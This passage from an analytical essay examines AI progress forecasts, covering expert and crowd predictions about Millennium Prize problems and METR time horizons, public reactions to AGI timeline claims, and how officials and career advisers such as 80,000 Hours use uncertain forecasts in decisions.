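LEAP's most striking mathematics forecast concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by 2025. That August and September, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another, or to substantially help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these answers from 277 experts:

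| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts | Median | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

Forecasters who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems. A sceptical expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them.

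AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours and drew heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Spain. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Both proofs passed checks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

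The event LEAP asked about hasn't happened under the question's terms, though most people would now say it has. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute won't consider a solution until a qualifying outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

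Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute's two-year waiting period would run until September 2028. The 2027 part of LEAP's question should therefore resolve No unless the institute changes its rules. The median expert's forecast of 10% will then count as slightly too high, although AI produced the proof more than 15 months before the deadline. Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and forecast 2%.

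The 2030 part could go either way. The Poincaré conjecture is the one problem solved earlier, and the Clay Mathematics Institute took seven years after the solution was published to announce that it met the institute's conditions. The Riemann proof could also take a long time. It arrived as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute calls the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and says there is still value in an unhurried evaluation.

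The question now looks very likely to resolve Yes by 2040, but that would be weak evidence against a 60% forecast, because a 90% forecast would have given that outcome only 1.5 times as much probability.

The early date doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose an expert in 2025 saw a 20% chance that AI would soon become superb at mathematics and solve a problem within a few years. Otherwise, the expert thought, progress would be slow, with a 50% chance of success by 2040. The overall forecast is

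$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The two proofs show that the fast possibility was correct. This counts in favour of people who gave it more than a 20% chance in 2025, but it doesn't show that 20% was unreasonable. The experts' shorter-range answers deserve more criticism. A solution has to be published by the end of 2028 to be recognised by the end of 2030, and the median expert gave that only a 20% chance, or less if they allowed for further delay.

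Small changes in wording produced very different forecasts from other crowds. Before the proofs, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance in Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which didn't require AI to be involved. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance. A third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. A journalist looking for "the crowd's view" on AI and the Millennium problems could have cited any of the three.

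### A forecast that nearly expired during the survey

METR estimates how long a software task can be before an AI model fails too often. It measures length by the time a human expert needs, so a model with an "80% time horizon" of three hours succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert three hours. (METR also publishes a 50% version, which gives much longer times.)

In the LEAP round that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes short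 of the experts'.

The question asks for the year's longest time, so later models can only raise the answer. If the time horizon kept doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach almost 7 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, a faster pace that METR has also found, it would reach about 12 hours. The median superforecaster on the same panel didn't expect 8 hours until 2028, the median expert until 2030, and the median member of the public until 2037.

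These are extrapolations from one noisy measurement. In a March note, METR (2026) suggests that different statistical assumptions could raise 80% time horizons by about 20%, though it is hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. A 10% increase would have been enough to put the Mythos figure above the experts' forecast without any new model.

The tasks have also changed. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A year-end figure from the new set therefore wouldn't be strictly comparable with the number people were forecasting.

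Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

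### Why good test forecasts don't vouch for an AGI date

The 2022 tournament's AI results look like four separate failures. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that AI would achieve all four. But a better language model tends to do better on every test, so anyone who underestimated language models in general was bound to miss several times. If each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, then *n* forecasts contain about as much information as

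$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. With an invented but plausible correlation of 0.6, the four results are worth about 1.4 independent ones. A hundred more tests of the same kind would never bring the total above 1.7. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five tests are also correlated, so the good results for 2025 have the same weakness.

Forecasts of test scores also show only how fast people expect AI to improve, while an AGI date also depends on how much further AI has to go. Suppose two people both correctly expect some measure of ability to double every eight months, but one thinks AGI needs 10 more doublings and the other thinks it needs 40. They will make identical forecasts for next year's tests and be rated equally accurate, yet one expects AGI in under 7 years and the other in almost 27.

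Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* with Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think test scores reveal about progress towards AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later.

The tournament produced a similar result for long-term danger. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their forecasts of the risks facing humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. Readers therefore can't use the short-range scores to choose between the optimists and the pessimists, though skill at short-range forecasting may still be useful over decades.

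AI may also be improving fastest on tests with clear answers. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. If AGI requires the kind of judgement that task does, a forecaster's skill at predicting mathematics and coding scores is weak evidence that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

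Long-range forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, or to transform the economy to the same degree. The second forecast was lower despite its later deadline, probably because its definition of AGI was much stricter.

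The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, and AI experts gave 9%, though only five experts answered. If he does, the superforecasters will have been much further off than the experts, but otherwise the two groups' accuracy will differ little because both expected a No.

### Adjusting for the misses

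A crowd that keeps missing in the same direction may still be useful if readers can correct for the error, but it can be hard to know how much to correct. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's 2025 contest and now works at METR, has underestimated AI progress more than once. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would rise from about 5 hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year, which already allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend. Within two months, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative.

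On the four percentage-scored tests in AI Digest's survey, AI's total improvement was about 28% larger than the median forecasts implied. Increasing every predicted gain by 28% to correct for this would have brought the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts closer to the results, but it would have raised the SWE-Bench Verified forecast to over 92%, further from the result of 81%. A correction based on the 2022 tournament would have been far larger and would have made the 2025 forecasts much too high.

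Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. Readers who adjust a crowd's latest forecast for past errors may be repeating a correction the crowd has already made.

It is still reasonable to expect next year's test scores to be somewhat higher than the median forecast, especially when a new model has almost reached that forecast already. The case for moving forecast AGI dates earlier is weaker. At least one of them, the old Metaculus median of October 2025 for "weakly general" AI, was already too early.

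## What the public does when told that advanced AI is near

One published experiment has tested how Americans react to different dates for the arrival of job-replacing AI. Earlier dates had little detectable effect on them.

### One text with three dates

Political scientists Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, ran the experiment in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. They randomly assigned each person to a control group or to one of three texts. Each text described experts predicting that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The year given for this was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the text. The control group saw no date.

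Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for these policies, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a text, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Both accounts describe the effects with words such as "modest" and don't give their sizes.

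The university's headline is misleading because the experiment measured whether a text made people worry more, and people who are already worried can also show no increase. The university also says in its announcement that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about their jobs, which conflicts with the abstract and with a later sentence in the announcement about the 2060 text.

The texts cited unnamed experts and gave a single year, with no probability or range. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people react to headlines like "experts expect AGI by 2030", but it didn't test how they react to a crowd forecast that gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030.

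### Was 2060 easier to believe?

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date may have seemed more credible than an imminent one. This is plausible, since people whose work still seemed normal might have doubted that AI would replace them within two years. But the study didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so this explanation is only a guess.

It also doesn't fit the result very well. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the question was about job loss within the next decade. Someone who fully believed the 2060 date would have had little reason to worry more about the years before 2034. Reading about machines replacing nurses may have made people think about the risk, whatever the predicted year.

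The groups were also quite small. Suppose each had 610 people and half of the control group said they were worried. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one text, the experiment would need that text to change the share of worried people by at least

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{610}} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. (The 2.8 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the 80% chance of detection.) Pooling the three texts lowers this to about 6.5 points, which may be why the pooled comparison found an effect on concern that most of the separate ones missed. The actual survey probably used rating scales, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points.

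ScienceBlog also says that the 2060 text caused more worry than the 2026 text, but this doesn't follow from one effect being significant and the other not. If the 2060 text had raised the share of worried people by 6 points and the 2026 text by 5, only the first would have passed the significance threshold of about 5.6 points, despite the effects being almost the same. A significant result could also be luck, because with three texts and one question, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one comparison will look significant even if none of the texts has any effect.

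People's existing beliefs could also have weakened the effect, since many Americans may have already expected advanced AI soon. In an earlier US survey of 2,000 people, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The 2030 text would have told someone with that view little new, and the 2060 text might have reassured them.

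### Arguments and dates

People do react to texts that give them more than a date. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. Some read a fictional three-paragraph political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic version combined a prediction of worse working conditions and fewer jobs with a promise to protect workers.

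| Statement | Change in the share who wanted politicians to intervene |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | down 2.6 points |
| Balanced | up 4.0 points |
| Pessimistic | up 6.7 points |

The two studies don't clearly conflict. With groups of 610, Menon and Zhang would have had about a two in three chance of detecting an effect as large as the pessimistic statement's, and less than a one in three chance of detecting one as large as the balanced statement's. They also asked about support for specific policies, whereas Battiston and colleagues found an increase in a general wish for intervention, with no obvious matching increase in support for specific policies.

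The balanced statement told readers that the future was uncertain and still increased demand for intervention. This suggests that people won't necessarily ignore a forecaster who admits uncertainty. But the statement also promised policies, so it is weak evidence about how people would react to a range of dates.

People changed what they wanted from politicians but didn't become more willing to campaign for it. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign an online petition about AI and automation by about 3 points. Across the survey, almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% signed.

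Before working with Menon, Zhang wrote a dissertation essay on how expert forecasts of automation shape Americans' beliefs and policy preferences. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises a paper by Zhang that reports three experiments. Making people more aware of workplace automation didn't increase their support for preparing workers for it. It also didn't reduce their opposition to globalisation, which it might have done if they had started to blame machines instead of foreign trade for lost jobs. Zhang's work therefore gives reason to doubt that warnings alone will create demand for retraining schemes.

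### The public's own dates

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the public, experts and superforecasters forecast when AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The public's median year was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

The three groups had nearly the same expectations for the end of 2026, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The table shows the time between the end of 2026 and the middle of each group's median year, divided by the number of doublings needed to reach eight hours.

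| Group | Median task length by the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.4 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 1.3 years |

When the survey opened, the record task length was 1.5 hours. The public's medians therefore imply that task length would double in eight months and then take more than seven years to double again. The medians come from separate questions, so it is possible that no individual believed this. Some people may have expected progress to stall, and others may not have connected the two answers.

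The public may also have given a later date because they misunderstood the milestone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and measurable results. The task times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what an experienced employee would. A person who pictured AI doing a full day's work in any office would reasonably have given a later date.

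Still, 2037 looks much too late. If task length kept doubling every four to seven months from METR's May measurement, it would reach eight hours between late October 2026 and late February 2027. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly. The experts' date of 2030 is probably also too late, but by less.

The public also changed its views less than experts and superforecasters did. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Over those nine months, the average expected level rose by 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.20 among experts, but by only 0.07 among the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. LEAP's public participants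 are unusually engaged, so lack of interest is unlikely to be the main reason their answers changed so little.

Older surveys found the opposite gap, with the public expecting advanced AI sooner than experts did. GovAI surveyed Americans and combined their answers using the same method as a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The Americans' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. GovAI also cites a study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median forecast was 2061 among experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI.

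Different definitions may explain part of this, since the researchers' version required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. GovAI thinks definitions matter little because an earlier pilot produced similar public forecasts, but the pilot wasn't a fair check because its definition required only the intelligence of an average person. The answer format matters too, because people who have no idea may say something close to 50% when asked for a probability but have no equivalent safe answer when asked for a year.

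Fors Connolly and colleagues simply asked whether each development would happen, and found much more scepticism among the public. Only 28.4% of the Swedes in their 2024 survey expected machines that could do every type of job, but 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Some respondents may have imagined a superintelligence that couldn't do manual jobs, but it seems more likely that many had never considered how the two questions were related.

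The public sometimes expects advanced AI later than experts do and sometimes earlier, depending on the year, the question and the people surveyed.

People don't need an early date to be worried. In the Swedish survey, 40.9% expected a major rise in unemployment, well above the share who expected machines to do every job. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. When so many people already want action, there are fewer people left for a nearer date to persuade. Menon and Zhang's survey took place more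 than two years before these polls, so people might react differently to the same texts now.

### The experiment nobody has published

No known experiment has given people the same AI forecast while varying its source (experts or a crowd) or whether it includes a probability or a range. Two recently registered trials study related questions, but neither has published results.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers an unrelated topic in economics. Participants can then opt in to learning new skills, which is a better test of whether they take the message seriously than asking for their opinion. None of the videos covers when AI will reach a particular milestone.

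*Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026) is a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning. The registration hides the design so that participants can't find out what the experiment tests. The results could be useful because people planning careers face similar decisions.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two formats of a crowd forecast, an experiment would need about 4,400 people per format, or seven times as many as in each of Menon and Zhang's groups.

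### Believing too readily and ignoring too much

An audience's views can also change quickly. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation, followed by audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

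The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from a few broad ranges, and 61% chose the same range both times. Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

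Gaining that much confidence from about an hour's discussion is a warning sign, though the newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time. The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. People may also have felt some pressure to agree. The study shows that a persuasive event can change minds about AI, but the event presented arguments about danger, while a forecasting website shows a date without a speaker to argue for it.

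Menon and Zhang's result doesn't rule out that some of their readers were just as credulous. If a text makes one person in ten start worrying and another one in ten dismiss the subject as hype, the average won't change. Kestin and Soares asked the same people twice, so they could see movement in both directions. Of those people, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

Ignoring a forecast is sometimes reasonable. Real forecasts existed near all three of Menon and Zhang's dates: Metaculus' median had been January 2026 for its easier AGI question and October 2031 for its harder one, and AI researchers had once given 2061. A reader who knew how much these forecasts differed had good reason not to change many plans because of one of them. The year 2026 is now almost over, and a student nurse who ignored the earliest date lost nothing by it. A programmer had more reason to pay attention,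 since AI can now do software tasks that take an expert hours.

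## How officials and career advisers use the forecasts

Officials and people choosing careers often have to act years before anyone can tell which forecasts were right. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise US policymakers on how to act under this uncertainty, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has reorganised its own work around the possibility of AGI by 2030. This evidence is directly about AI forecasts, but it consists of advice and a few people's accounts of their own reasoning. No known study has measured how often a crowd forecast changes a policy or a career.

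### Planning for several dates

Sarma and colleagues want officials to ask how to prepare for a range of futures, rather than when AGI will arrive. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and agencies could plan for early AGI in the same way. Some steps, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. Others, such as strict emergency safety rules, make sense only if AGI is close.

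Officials can also wait for different evidence depending on the policy. Security agencies should respond once someone demonstrates a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but legislators need years to set up the system to deliver it.

Officials can't work out from scenarios alone how much to spend on each one. Sarma and colleagues admit that a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any level of spending. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord keeps rough probabilities, dividing one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. (Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier.)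 On those figures, an official who planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Ord also expects some ministers to hear that experts disagree and pick whichever credible date suits them. That would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

### When to think again

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers in advance. If AI could independently complete a software project lasting several weeks, or substantially automated more than half of AI research, officials would need to revise any plan that assumed AGI was far away.

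They don't want these triggers to set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy, and nobody can foresee every situation that would need a response. This is sensible, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that commits them to nothing. An agency could at least promise a formal review within a month of a trigger being met.

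A more practical problem with the trigger about AI research is that the best evidence, such as records of who or what wrote the code, belongs to the AI companies. An official might not find out that AI had passed 50% until long afterwards.

### What a 20% chance leaves out

According to Sarma and colleagues, decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show how their choices would affect the outcome. Suppose forecasters see a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a power grid by 2030, and a 50% chance that Congress will fund a programme that tests AI models for hacking ability. The chance of an attack could be 20% with or without the programme, which would make the programme useless against this threat. Or it could be 30% without the programme and 10% with it, which also averages 20%. To tell these cases apart, an official needs two conditional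 forecasts, one assuming the programme is funded and one assuming it isn't.

Conditional forecasts can mislead too. If Congress would fund the programme only after a series of alarming attacks, a blackout might be more likely with the programme than without it, even though the programme helped prevent blackouts. Organisers would need to ask forecasters what would happen if Congress funded it for a reason unrelated to attacks.

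A 20% forecast on its own can still help officials prepare for an event, because preparing, like carrying an umbrella, doesn't change the event's probability. If spare grid equipment costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a blackout, it is worth buying if the chance of a blackout is 20%, but not if it is 5%. The missing information matters more when officials are trying to prevent the event.

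Researchers have known about this problem for years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small group of experts what the field should study. One of the highest priorities was how to make forecasts "action-guiding".

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also affect what it predicts, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Their main example is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation that the number of transistors on a chip was growing steadily. The semiconductor industry put the trend into its planning documents, and each company invested to keep up because it expected its rivals to do so.

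The same could happen with AGI. Suppose a widely quoted median forecast moves from 2035 to 2030, and investors respond by paying for data centres they would otherwise have postponed. AI companies use them to train larger models, and AGI arrives sooner than it would have, which makes the forecast look better than it was.

It is hard to tell how much of this is happening. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts investment in AI infrastructure that year at about $600 billion, which would need roughly as much revenue every year to pay off. But companies might earn that if current growth continued for a couple of years, even without superintelligence. Rapid sales growth is a more direct reason to invest than a date on a forecasting site.

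Ord gives an example of AI timelines influencing policy. When the White House drafted its limits on chip exports to China, Ord writes, it considered that the limits might push China to build a better chip industry of its own, but it was focused on shorter timelines. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up, and the limits may have helped it get ahead. Ord doesn't say whether officials took their timelines from a crowd forecast.

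Forecasting an early date could also delay AGI by alarming governments into regulating it. Forecasts can influence one another too. The Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* lists factors including "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself" and the November update in which the *AI 2027* team moved its dates earlier. If the Metaculus median then moves earlier as well, a reader may mistake one piece of evidence for two.

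RAND's researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies their review discusses, to draft most of its text from their outlines. They then revised the drafts and checked every citation. They found references to papers that didn't exist, misattributed quotations and claims that were more confident than their sources. They noticed no consistent bias, but stayed alert to blind spots that the models might share. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, although they relied on those organisations' models to draft the review.

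### How 80,000 Hours reads the dates

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters.

| Group | 25% chance of AGI by | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | 2026 | They have a reason to hype their work |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | about 2032 | They aren't trained forecasters |
| Metaculus | 2027 | Its users are unusually interested in AI |
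| Superforecasters (2022) | 2047 | They answered before ChatGPT and know less about AI |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters (2023) | about 2029 | Its members are also unusually interested in AI |

The last three groups used the same definition, so a difference in wording can't explain the 20 years between Metaculus and the superforecasters. 80,000 Hours concluded that these forecasts don't settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030. But its review argues that if 30% of experts said your plane was going to explode, you wouldn't ignore them just because the other 70% disagreed. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because missing a flight is a much smaller sacrifice than changing careers.

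That same month, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on AGI because it was "plausible" that companies would develop it by 2030. A critic objected to the announcement's use of Metaculus' AGI question as evidence. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said it was there mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. A footnote said the Metaculus definition differed from the one 80,000 Hours used, but staff had cut it from the forum version to save space.

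The organisation's advice doesn't depend on a single date for AGI. Qureshi (2026) interviewed its co-founder Benjamin Todd, who set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd thinks new graduates needn't bet on the earliest date, because they have far less influence to use now than senior officials do. He also wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because the pay gap is large today and might take a long time to disappear.

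### A puzzled reader

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether Metaculus' dates undercut 80,000 Hours' advice. At the time, Metaculus forecast "weak" AGI in 2027 and the first general system in 2038, with superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. The reader couldn't see why there would be 11 years between weak AGI and the first general system.

The reader was right to be suspicious. If the ten months started with the weak system, superintelligence would arrive by 2028, and it would hardly need another decade to put together the model car that the harder question requires. If they started with the harder system, the dates could all be consistent, because robotics might take an extra 11 years. One reply called the gap an inconsistency that people had already pointed out at least twice. This was reassuring, but it didn't help the reader decide what to do. (By October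 2026 the gap had shrunk to about three years.)

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, written by an 80,000 Hours adviser in early 2023, gives a more useful answer. It uses a Metaculus forecast with a median AGI arrival date of July 2027. The forecast gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive during 2027, a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that someone had already built it. Excluding that 9%, the chance of still having time after a six-year delay was 41/91, or 45%. So even if work done after AGI were worthless, the delay would be worthwhile if it made a person's work at least 2.2 times as valuable.

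The adviser then warned against taking these numbers literally, since nobody can forecast AGI reliably. The extra uncertainty should spread the probability over more years, which makes planning around the median even less sensible. A commenter objected that as forecasts moved earlier, fewer people should probably be doing PhDs. Both can be right, because earlier dates could change the decision for people who were undecided, while suitability for research still matters more for most people.

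Some people treat the median forecast as a deadline. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people giving up projects that might not peak until 2029 and spending months looking for faster ones, which turn out to be worse.

Plans based on the latest forecast would soon need to change. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how timelines shortened early that year and lengthened in the second half. Timelines had begun to shorten again before the piece came out, and Wiblin, who presented it, has called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

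### One decision, worked two ways

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40,000 a year and could spend 2027 and 2028 on a course, with no income, and then earn $60,000 a year. Suppose also that there are no fees or interest, and that AI ends both jobs on the day it passes the tests in Metaculus' harder question.

In October 2026 the median for that question was November 2030. If the bookkeeper treats the median as a definite date and rounds it to the end of the year, keeping the job brings in four years' pay, or $160,000. Retraining brings in two years' pay at the higher rate, or $120,000, so the bookkeeper keeps the job.

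But that forecast put half the probability between April 2028 and October 2036, a quarter before that period and a quarter after it. The calculation below uses one example date for each range.

| AI ends both jobs at the end of | Chance | Keep the job | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | $40,000 | $0 |
| 2031 | 50% | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| 2046 | 25% | $800,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | $310,000 | $360,000 |

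On average, retraining now leaves a bookkeeper $50,000 better off, but only because the gain is so large if AI arrives late. It still has a 75% chance of being the worse choice, so a bookkeeper with no savings could reasonably keep the job.

The answer can also depend on the person's aims. In the comments on *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster argues that people trying to make AI safer should mostly plan for early dates, when fewer others would be working on the problem and the danger would be greater. If the table measured useful safety work instead of income, and that work counted three times as much in the 2027 case and a third as much in the 2046 case, starting immediately would again be the better choice.

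### Is a weak forecast better than none?

Another person who replied to the puzzled reader thought these forecasts shouldn't guide anyone, because nobody has shown that crowds can predict so far ahead, especially for something that has never happened. Someone else said they would still trust Metaculus over a newspaper opinion piece on a subject they knew little about. The sceptic answered that neither is worth anything if both are pure noise.

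The sceptic is right that being better than an opinion piece is a low standard. But the bookkeeper has to decide in January, and a decision that ignores AI still implies a forecast. Someone who takes the course because it will pay off over 20 years has in effect given the 2046 row a probability of 100%, which is far more confident than any forecast on Metaculus. The published forecast may not be better than the unstated one, but the bookkeeper can compare them once both are written down.

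A forecast also only needs to be accurate enough for the decision. If the first two rows keep their one-to-two ratio, retraining has the higher average whenever the chance of the late date is above about 9%. The bookkeeper therefore only needs to know whether the true figure is likely to be above 9%, not whether 25% is correct.

Ord reasons similarly about writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive first at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If that chance were doubled, the book would still keep 60%, which could easily be enough to make it the best option. The six-year PhD is harder to judge if it would roughly double the value of someone's work, because that is close to the adviser's break-even point of 2.2 times, and existing forecasts aren't accurate enough to show which side of it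 the PhD falls on.
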